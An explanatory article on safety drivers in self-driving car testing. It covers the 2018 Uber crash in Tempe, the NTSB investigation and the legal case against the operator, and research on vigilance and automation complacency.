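# Human safety drivers in autonomous vehicle testing and their legal responsibility

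## What does a safety driver do in a self-driving test car?

A safety driver sits at the controls of a self-driving test car on public roads, watches the traffic and the car's behavior, and takes over when the software fails. Companies also call this person a vehicle operator, a safety operator or a test driver, and engineering standards use the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver". *Safety driver* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, also includes the duty to keep the car within the conditions its developers built it for.

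The job came to wide public attention after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash and, step by step, how Uber expected its safety drivers to work. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes without assigning legal fault.

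### The system under test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and monitors the road in place of a human. Uber's version in 2018 used a modified Volvo SUV with a laser scanner on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Software combined their readings, sorted nearby objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", predicted where each would go, and planned the car's path around them. On its test routes, the car changed lanes, overtook slow cars, turned and stopped at lights without help.

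An ADS's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is supposed to work. In Tempe, Uber limited testing to routes it had mapped in advance, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed testing at night. The software would not engage off a mapped route, but Uber relied on the safety driver to enforce the weather limit.

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, defines in *J3016* (2018). At Levels 1 and 2, the system handles speed, steering or both, but the human still drives, watching the road and correcting the system whenever it goes wrong. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving within its domain, and the person may stop supervising but must take over when the system requests it. If a part breaks or conditions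 move outside its domain, a Level 4 ADS brings the car to a safe state on its own, for example by pulling over. A Level 5 ADS has no limits on where or when it can drive. The 2021 edition replaced the 2018 text but kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021).

Robotaxi developers are building Level 4 systems, and under J3016 a person riding in a Level 4 car is a passenger with no duties. A Level 4 prototype can still need a safety driver ready to brake, because the levels describe a system's design and not how well it works. The manufacturer sets the level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a "role" as the one the design assigns, whatever the person or the system actually does. A prototype can therefore be Level 4 on its first day in traffic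 because its engineers intend it to handle its own failures, even though nobody yet knows whether it can.

The test is meant to find out whether the automated driving system (ADS) can drive without human help, and until that is known, a human has to make up for whatever it can't do. The safety driver therefore does roughly what the driver of a Level 2 car does, supervising constantly and standing ready to take control "with or without warning", in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. But while a Level 2 driver watches the road because the system can recognize only some of what is there, a safety driver repeats a job that the ADS is already doing, perhaps well for hours on end, on the assumption that it will eventually do it badly.

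### A shift from briefing to debriefing

A safety driver's work starts before the car moves. Cannon's *What's it like from the pilot seat of an autonomous truck?* (2021) describes how Ruben Cardenas, a safety driver for the truck developer Plus, routinely met engineers and dispatchers to learn what they wanted tested that day, such as merging or slowing to a stop. The fullest written template for this preparation is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry guide. It recommends a briefing at least once a day on software updates since the crew's last test, known limitations of the system, the route, the weather, and what to do after a crash. An update can change how the car merges, for example, and a safety driver who has not heard about it may misjudge which behavior is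 normal.

The driver then walks around the vehicle. The consortium's list covers the tires, windshield, lights and batteries, and whether the sensors are clean and firmly mounted. Uber's safety drivers also checked the button that switches off the ADS, the dash cameras and the tablet they used to communicate with the system.

On the route, an Uber safety driver engaged the ADS by pulling up a red knob on the center console and then pressing a silver button behind it. Company procedure then required drivers to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot hovering above the brake pedal. Uber told investigators that this posture was meant to speed up takeovers and keep the driver more alert. Other companies used other postures. Joe VanOflen, who led operations at the startup Drive.ai, kept one hand on the wheel, according to Futurism's *Hands-Free Conversation*.

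While the ADS drives, the safety driver watches the road ahead and how the car responds to it. They also take notes, which are a large part of what engineers get from a day's testing. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) called safety drivers the researchers' "eyes and ears". Uber's safety drivers used a tablet to tag unusual things outside (such as a stopped school bus), strange actions by the ADS, and equipment faults. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only entries that took one or two touches. Until the autumn of 2017, a second operator in the passenger seat did this tagging on a laptop. Uber then gave the task to the safety driver, who now had a reason to look down at a screen while responsible for watching the road.

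An Uber safety driver could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing the red knob back down. Any of these immediately switched off the automated driving system (ADS), and the safety driver then drove manually until they turned it back on. Most takeovers are routine. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The safety driver took control three seconds later, tagged the event, and turned the ADS back on ten seconds after that.

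A switch from automated to manual driving is called a disengagement, but definitions of the word vary. California's testing rules use it for cases where the technology fails or where safety requires the test driver to take over. In everyday use it covers any switch-off, including the end of a planned test or a driver who wants a break, so the consortium avoids the word. Two companies' disengagement totals are hard to compare unless one knows which switch-offs each company counted.

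Shifts lasted about eight hours when Claims Journal (2018) surveyed the industry, and the consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of ADS operation as a baseline. At the end of a shift, the crew reports to the engineers on whether the test met its aims, what the system did unexpectedly, the road conditions, and every unplanned takeover. A separate team reviews any new situations, and the next crew is briefed on the limitations found.

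### Takeovers with and without an alert

Some takeovers begin with a signal from the car. Uber's system sounded an early tone when it could predict that automated driving would end, for example because the route was about to leave the mapped area. If the safety driver did nothing, another tone sounded and the car began to slow. A sensor error or a data-recording fault could also end automated driving suddenly, in which case the tone sounded at the moment it ended.

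In other takeovers, the safety driver acts only on their own judgement that the car is about to make a mistake. The job exists chiefly for these unprompted takeovers. The software can only alert the driver to a problem it detects. Detection is fairly easy when a sensor fails or the car reaches the edge of its map. But if the software has mistaken a person for a parked vehicle, every component may be working normally, with no fault to trigger an alert. Road testing is largely a search for such errors, because engineers have not yet found them.

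Uber's design relied on the safety driver in some dangerous situations even when the software recognized the danger. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The ADS then held back its brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. At 45 mph, a car covers about 66 feet in that second. The safety driver heard no alert when the pause began. If the hazard remained afterwards, the ADS braked only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded a tone and slowed gradually. Uber removed the pause after the crash and has since allowed the ADS to brake hard even when that can only reduce the force of an impact.

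Unprompted takeovers are also harder to get right. The safety driver has to decide whether the car has seen what they see, and it usually has. Uber's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so the main sign that the software had registered a pedestrian was that the car began to slow. Waiting for that sign leaves less room to stop. From 45 mph, a car braking at 7 meters per second squared takes roughly 95 feet to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. Taking over early interrupts the test and may hide how the software would have behaved. Uber expected its safety drivers to step in during an emergency only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. That instruction makes sense for collecting data, but it pushes the decision toward the last possible moment.

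The task gets no easier as the software improves. The consortium's guide notes that as failures become rarer, safety drivers have to stay vigilant for longer between them. It recommends choosing people who are interested in the technology but not "naively confident" in it.

### Other people who watch automated cars

A safety driver has much the same duty to watch as the owner of a car with driver assistance. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, states that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. But the owner receives no training and uses a finished feature with known limits. The safety driver is an employee who supervises an unfinished system whose limits are still unknown, and has instructions about what to test and record.

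A remote assistant works from an office and advises a vehicle that has no driver. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, distinguishes these jobs by who has to notice a problem. A person who must notice the problem and step in is a supervisor, wherever they sit. If the automation must notice it and request help, the person who answers is a decider. A remote assistant is typically a decider. The vehicle sends a question, such as whether a traffic light is red or whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus, and the assistant replies. The assistant doesn't need to watch the vehicle between questions.

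Robotaxi companies have argued that remote assistants therefore carry no responsibility for safety. Koopman persuasively rejects this, because there is no point in asking an assistant a question unless the answer could change what the vehicle does, and in that case a wrong answer can cause a crash. Remote assistants therefore have a duty of care, though a narrower one than a safety driver's. Remote workers can also do much more than advise. A person in a data center who continuously watches one vehicle with a replica steering wheel or a stop button is a supervisor in Koopman's sense. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) left out remote test driving on the grounds that too little was known about it to give even preliminary advice.

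Some vehicles carry a monitor in the passenger seat who has few controls, perhaps only a way to stop the car. The monitor also supervises, since they must notice danger unprompted, but they cannot steer around a cyclist, and in fast traffic a sudden stop may itself be dangerous. SAE's definition of an in-vehicle fallback test driver requires someone able to respond with the brakes, accelerator, steering and gear selector, so it excludes a monitor with only a stop button. A second operator in the same seat instead logs events and helps watch the road while someone else sits ready at the wheel.

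### Where safety drivers still work

By late 2026, cars with no one in the driver's seat had become ordinary in parts of the United States. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reported in August that driverless cars for hire had arrived, though only in some cities. Waymo started offering driverless rides in San Antonio in 2026, and Tesla followed on November 9. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November. These figures do not show how many of the cars were carrying passengers on a given day.

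Companies now use safety drivers mostly at the start of a program, when they bring a new vehicle or a new combination of car and software onto the road. For example, when Uber returned to the field with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro, it put more than 100 electric SUVs on public roads in San Francisco and Houston, each with a person in the driver's seat (Kothari, 2026, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*). That phase began in December 2025, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026). California issued a permit for testing without a driver in May 2026, and the companies announced the first such tests in November, beginning in four Bay Area cities south of San Francisco. They did not name Houston as a location for the first driverless phase.

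It is harder to tell how many test trucks still carry a safety driver. Cannon wrote in 2021 that a person had been involved in nearly every test mile up to then, but that claim is too old to show current practice. The occupation still exists. In July 2026 SAE International issued *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, a procedure for examining test drivers and certifying their skill level.

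When nobody is in the car, someone or something else has to make the judgements a safety driver used to make, including those about weather, which Uber had left to the person at the wheel. In May 2026, floodwater washed a Waymo vehicle off a road in San Antonio. Waymo recalled vehicles and said by October that it had fixed the problem.

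## What happened to the Uber operator after the 2018 Tempe crash?

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide, a more serious crime, almost three years earlier. The plea ended the case before trial, so no jury decided the two sides' main dispute, which was what Vasquez was looking at when her eyes were off the road.

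### The last drive

Vasquez was 44 and had worked for Uber's self-driving division since June 2017. She had completed the test route, an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, 73 times in automated mode. According to the NTSB, Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On Sunday, March 18, 2018, she started her shift at 7:30 p.m. and inspected the car. About 15 minutes before she drove out, the camera facing her seat recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the center console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view.

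The car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Investigators found from the cabin video that the operator looked down toward the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first loop, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car hit Herzberg 23.5 minutes later. At the 45 mph limit there, a car covers about a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

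The ADS drove continuously for the last 19 minutes. In the final three minutes or so, Vasquez looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Her final look down began about six seconds before the impact, while Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Car and software | Vasquez |
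|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Car is reaching 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Car leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| About 1 | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
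| 0.02 | Car is moving at 39 mph | Steers left, which switches off the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | Car is moving at 37 mph | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

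Herzberg died. Vasquez was unhurt and called 911. A police officer trained to recognize drug use examined her and found no grounds for a test, and the NTSB ruled out impairment and fatigue as factors. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's weak oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing causes.

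### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The first public statements suggested that nobody could have avoided the crash. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, quoted Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, as telling the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid in any driving mode because Herzberg came out of the shadows. Moir had watched the car's video, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact.

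The video made the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police placed an officer of similar height, in similar dark clothing, on the road with a bicycle. A second officer drove the crashed SUV toward her at 5 mph and could see her from 637 feet. That distance is generous, since the second officer was driving slowly and knew to look for someone. Kratter and Morrison also objected that the first officer was at least 10 feet farther into the road than Herzberg would have been when the car was that far away, and that plants on the median would have hidden Herzberg.

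Instead of using the 637 feet, the NTSB measured from the point where the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. Drivers in a bend tend to look along their own lane and might miss someone off to the side. When the road straightened, Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's, where an attentive driver would normally be looking.

At 44 mph, the SUV would take about 2.1 seconds and 70 feet to stop if it braked at 0.92 g, the average deceleration that police measured on that road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The 1.9-second limit is, apart from rounding, the 3.9 seconds available minus the 2.1 needed to stop.

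Calculating from distance gives the driver longer to react, though the NTSB did not publish this result and it is only arithmetic on its figures. Subtracting the 70 feet of braking from 243 leaves 173 feet, which a car at 44 mph covers in about 2.7 seconds. The two answers differ because the 3.9-second figure is based on the car moving at close to full speed throughout, while a braking car covers only half as much ground in the same time. Someone who braked after 1.9 seconds would have stopped with roughly 50 feet to spare. Neither calculation accounts for the many drivers who brake gently at first.

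The police evidence that an average driver could have stopped in time was weaker than it sounded. Detective Kasey Marsland reduced the 637 feet to 143 to allow for drivers who aren't expecting a pedestrian. He told the grand jury, the citizens who decide whether a case should go forward, that an average person could have stopped within that distance. According to Kratter and Morrison, he also told the jurors that he had used the slowest published reaction time. His report gave a range of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, but his conclusion used 0.5 seconds, which he had estimated from Vasquez's own eye movements. By his report's calculations, a driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would still have hit Herzberg at 12 mph.

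The arithmetic supports the lawyers' argument. From 143 feet, a driver at the speed Marsland used has about 1.2 seconds to begin braking, and a driver who takes 1.25 seconds travels about five feet too far before stopping. Jurors heard that the crash was easily avoidable, but not how narrow the margin was under the detective's own assumptions.

But the NTSB's 243 feet would not have helped Kratter and Morrison, who also argued that it would have led to "a completely different conclusion". With 100 more feet, the same slow driver would have stopped about 90 feet short of Herzberg. Even on the police figures that are worst for the prosecution, the car would have hit her at 12 mph instead of 39. The NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact holds under all of these assumptions.

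### The indictment

Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 its county attorney, Sheila Polk, decided that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*. The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded not guilty.

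Section 13-1102 of the Arizona Revised Statutes defines negligent homicide as causing another person's death with criminal negligence. Prosecutors must show that the defendant failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, and that this failure was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, but the defendant does not have to have known that anyone was in danger.

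In 2021, Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. Arizona allows this if prosecutors presented the case unfairly, for example by leaving out evidence that clearly pointed toward innocence. A defendant cannot argue at this stage that the evidence was too weak. The lawyers mainly objected that the jurors had heard a false account of which phone Vasquez was looking at. They also objected that the jurors had not heard about the NTSB's findings against Uber or a 48-minute call in which an Uber manager warned a Tempe detective about the company's approach to safety.

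Two of their legal objections concerned the definition of the offense, starting with its reasonable person standard. Marsland told the grand jury that he was mostly concerned with "what we expect of most people", and he had not looked closely at the car's technology. Kratter and Morrison replied that the legal standard is a reasonable person in the defendant's situation, which for Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself. The NTSB had described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. The lawyers argued that if most people in her position would become distracted in the same way, her distraction could not be a gross deviation from that standard.

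That argument is strong against comparing the operator with ordinary drivers, but it goes too far. The NTSB called her distraction typical of complacency, which does not mean that every safety driver would have looked away for a third of the trip. Even a common lapse can be gross, because the legal standard is what a reasonable person would do, and what most people do is only evidence of that.

The second objection was about causation. Under Arizona law, conduct causes a death only if the death would not have happened without it, and the lawyers found no sign in the transcript that prosecutors had read this rule to the jurors. They wanted the jury to consider Herzberg's methamphetamine use, her crossing where signs prohibited it, and Uber's decision to disable Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.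 But a death can have several causes under this rule, so proving that Uber's choice was one would not have ruled out Vasquez's inattention as another.

The lawyers' argument that a pedestrian was hard to foresee was weaker. They wrote that Vasquez had driven the loop 73 times "without ever encountering a jaywalker". But she had told NTSB investigators that she and other safety drivers routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the ADS was driving, though her statement was not limited to this route. The lawyers fairly objected to Marsland calling the crash site a "high pedestrian area". The city counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number that day.

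A judge denied the motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. The indictment stood, but the judge did not decide whose account of the phones was right. In their written response, prosecutors had said that Vasquez could present her account at trial and that they did not have to give a grand jury every theory that might help her.

### The dispute over the phones

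Police and prosecutors said Vasquez was watching the talent show *The Voice* on her phone. Marsland testified that the cabin video showed her looking toward her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing.

The NTSB reached the same conclusion from three pieces of evidence. Video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the console. The streaming company's records, which police had obtained, showed that her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., a period that covers the entire drive. The tablet's data ruled out the innocent explanation she gave investigators, that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The data contain no entry by her, and no prompt for one, in the 19 minutes between her turning the ADS back on and the crash.

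The operator's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, accepted that the show was playing but said she was only listening to it. Police had taken two LG phones from her, a personal one in a gold case and a work one in a black case, and found the Hulu streaming app only on the gold phone. The lawyers said the video showed her placing the black phone by her knee before the drive and picking up the gold one from the passenger seat after the crash to make a call. In their account, the show's sound came through the car's Bluetooth connection, which Uber allowed, and she looked down to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program Uber used to reach its crews. They said Uber required safety drivers to follow these messages and reprimanded those who were slow to answer.

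This exposes a gap in the official account. The records identify a streaming account and the video shows a phone, but neither proves that the phone on the console was the one playing the show. The NTSB inferred that it was, and the inference fails if the lawyers are right about the colors of the phone cases. Kratter and Morrison (2022) complained in *Demand For Dismissal* that prosecutors had never tried to rebut their reading of the video and had simply called it an "alternate account of the events".

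The defense account has gaps too. Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone was on the passenger seat, which puts neither phone by her knee. She also said she had been looking at the tablet. She may have misremembered after a fatal crash, but her explanation to investigators did not include the messages.

Nor is there a record of messages arriving at the moments when she looked down. The lawyers wrote that, to their knowledge, the police extraction software of 2018 could not detect Slack messages, and that the app was on both phones. The gap in the phone data therefore cannot show that she wasn't reading Slack, but it provides no support for saying that she was. Phoenix New Times pointed out that the theory did not fully explain why she kept looking at the console. (Its article gives her longest look as 26 minutes, where the NTSB has 26.5 seconds.)

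Uber's written policy banned cell phone use, and using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal. Kratter and Morrison said that in practice the company told safety drivers not to touch their phones but expected them to follow Slack, and let them look away from the road for up to five seconds to do required tasks. On that account, much of the operator's looking down was permitted, but her 6.9-second look in the last three minutes and her 26.5-second look were not.

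Whether the operator was watching a show or reading work messages makes no difference to the braking calculation, because either would have taken her eyes off the road. It matters more for how much blame she deserves. A safety driver who watches a show has chosen entertainment over her job, while one who reads messages her employer insists she read has been given two conflicting tasks. A jury might have found it much harder to call reading those messages a gross deviation.

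### The plea and sentence

In June 2022, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, wrote to Maricopa County Attorney Rachel Mitchell demanding that she dismiss the case. Mitchell's office had just moved to fire another prosecutor, April Sponsel, for excessive charges and for misleading grand juries. The lawyers quoted the office's criticisms of Sponsel and argued that the prosecutors in Vasquez's case had made the same mistakes, above all by not checking the detective's account against the video. They also wrote that Judge David Garbarino had raised the issue of the phones with prosecutors at a settlement conference, and that a prosecutor had replied only that this was the "defense's position". Mitchell's office told ABC15 that the judge had already ruled on these issues.

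The case ended in a plea agreement after another year. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told Garbarino that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Garbarino accepted the agreement and imposed the three years of supervised probation. Mitchell said the sentence was appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

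Unlike negligent homicide, endangerment doesn't require that anyone die or even be hurt. Section 13-1201 of the Arizona Revised Statutes defines it as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Both offenses require a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave, but endangerment also requires that the defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it. The offense is a felony if the risk was of imminent death and a misdemeanor otherwise.

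| | Negligent homicide | Endangerment |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The defendant caused a death | The defendant created a substantial risk of imminent death or injury |
| State of mind | Criminal negligence: she failed to perceive the risk | Recklessness: she knew of the risk and disregarded it |

Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to a lesser crime that requires a more blameworthy state of mind. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that she caused Herzberg's death, the element the defense could most readily contest by pointing to Uber's software and the disabled brakes. Vasquez avoided a homicide conviction.

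Her admission of recklessness fits poorly with her lawyers' earlier argument that she expected short looks at her phone to be safe and that Uber had led her to believe Volvo's emergency braking was active. A person who believes both may be careless, but it's hard to say that she is consciously disregarding a serious risk. However, her job was to catch the car's mistakes, and she knew from experience that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. A jury could have inferred from this that she understood the danger of looking away, but prosecutors never had to prove it because she pleaded guilty.

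Vasquez was convicted of an undesignated felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanor if the defendant completes probation. Until a judge does so, Arizona law treats the offense as a felony. Vasquez's three-year probation, if it ran in full, would have ended in July 2026.

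## Why do people stop paying attention to automation that works?

People miss the failures of reliable automation for two reasons. In the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, even when they are trying hard. In automation complacency, people look away from the task because they trust the automation. The NTSB saw complacency in Vasquez's distraction. It can happen early, as her longest look down came only about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. A rest break can restore a tired watcher, but it doesn't give a person who trusts the car a new reason to watch it.

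### Watching for rare events

In 1943, British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. People spent two hours watching a projected line move in regular steps, like a clock hand, and looking for occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

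Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of about 75 years of research, that a phone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on the watcher's performance reduced or removed the drop in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to laziness.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, applied these results to automated industry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human, including noticing when the automation goes wrong. Mackworth's work had already shown that people do this badly after about half an hour. Operators also lose manual skills they don't practice, which leaves them less able to take over in an unusual situation. Better automation makes both problems worse because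 it gives the operator less to see and do.

Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which means monitoring for rare but critical events, from the more active attention that a busy scene demands. Driving down a long, empty highway is their example of vigilance, and driving in a city at rush hour is their example of active attention. A safety driver downtown falls between the two, because there is plenty of traffic to watch but the software errors they are there to catch may not happen all day.

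### Missed signals and higher thresholds

Psychologists use signal detection theory to work out why an observer misses something. The theory assumes that every event leaves an impression on the observer, and that real signals leave stronger impressions on average than harmless events do, though their strengths overlap. The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the impressions. The observer's criterion is how strong an impression has to be before they report a signal. An observer whose sensitivity falls has more trouble telling real signals from harmless events, while one whose criterion rises misses more signals but raises fewer false alarms.

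Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether a watcher's criterion for reporting events or sensitivity to them changes during a long watch. Some early investigators thought that the criterion rises when events come slowly and that sensitivity falls when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate note recent doubts about the fall in sensitivity, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of the studies. They also suggest a simpler possibility: the watcher may stop attending for a while, by looking away or daydreaming. A daydreaming watcher reports nothing, so in the data this looks much like a higher criterion and lower sensitivity.

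People are also more likely to miss rare signals from the start. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared in 2 to 36 percent of the rows. When it was rarer, people caught a smaller share of the larger disks and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if they were less willing to report signals when they expected fewer of them.

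That adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to make as few errors as possible. The observer should report a signal only when the evidence for it outweighs the odds against it. Those odds are 9 to 1 if one event in 10 is a signal, and 999 to 1 if one in 1,000 is, so the same ambiguous sign can justify a response in the first case but not in the second. A safety driver should act on much weaker evidence than this rule requires, because missing a pedestrian is far worse than taking over unnecessarily. But after seeing the car brake for pedestrians thousands of times, drivers learn to wait for stronger evidence.

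### Forty minutes in a simulated self-driving car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement also appears in automated driving. Participants sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself past vehicles stopped at intersections. They had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever a vehicle had stopped in a dangerous position, which the simulated automation could not detect. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the 22 young adults detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and found the task difficult and stressful.

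One explanation of the vigilance decrement is underload, in which the watcher has so little to do that they get bored and their mind wanders. Another is overload, in which constant watching uses up attention faster than the watcher can recover it. The remedy depends on the cause, because an extra task, such as tagging events on a tablet, might help a bored safety driver but would make an overloaded one do worse.

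Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarizes a second experiment that the same researchers ran to decide between them. Sixty students rode through fog at a simulated 60 mph. Stopped cars emerged from the fog and stayed visible for about a third of a second. The students had to report any car that stuck out 15 inches into the lane, as about one in 19 did.

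The researchers split the students into four groups of 15. Half of the students passed a stopped car every two seconds and half every four seconds. Within each half, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road for one group and appeared on either side at random for the other. If boredom caused the decrement, students on the busier and less predictable drives should have stayed more alert.

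Students detected fewer hazards when cars came faster and when they could not predict which side a hazard would be on. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive, depending on the group, and nearly all of the drop came between the first 10 minutes and the second. Even in the first 10 minutes, the best group caught only about 88 percent of the hazards. Greenlee told the Texas public radio station KTTZ, in *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, that the drops across the team's studies ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

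Greenlee and his colleagues concluded that overload was the cause, but their data support this only in part. Overload should also make performance fall faster when the task is harder. Performance did fall most in the hardest drive and least in the easiest, but the differences were small enough to be chance, possibly because the groups were too small to reveal a real effect. The experiment therefore shows that people monitor less well throughout a more demanding drive, but not that exhaustion causes the decline.

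The students' criterion for calling a car dangerous also became stricter during the drive, so they raised fewer false alarms. The researchers suspected the practice session, in which 10 percent of the stopped cars were dangerous, compared with about 5 percent in the real drive. The students may have taken time to adjust to the lower rate. But they also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, which a stricter criterion cannot explain.

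Complacency is an unlikely explanation for the decline. In Rice University's summary, DeLucia suggested that it might be responsible, because people get used to the car doing the driving. But the researchers had taken away the students' phones, so nothing competed for their attention, and had told them that the automation could not see the hazards, so they had no reason to rely on it to spot them. The students' ability to detect hazards declined even though they were following instructions.

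Newer experiments have not settled what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) reports two experiments in which people followed a moving target, as in driving, while responding to some signals and ignoring others for about 12 minutes. The results fit the overload and underload theories, as well as a third theory, in which attention drifts because something else seems more worthwhile. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still consider the cause of the decrement one of the field's central open problems.

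### Trusting what has always worked

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People then give the least attention to the task that seems to be running fine without them. When nothing goes wrong, this seems justified, and they look even less the next time. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not cure it.

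It is usually sensible to check reliable things less often, so calling someone complacent requires a standard for how often they should check. A factory operator with twelve gauges, for example, should check the steady ones less. A safety driver is supposed to watch all the time, but the tablet in Uber's test vehicles competed for the driver's attention, and complacency develops under that kind of competition.

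The first failure after a long stretch of perfect performance is the most dangerous, because people respond to it very poorly. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes earlier research on this effect in aviation and other automated systems. It also cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

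### Crashing with their eyes on the hazard

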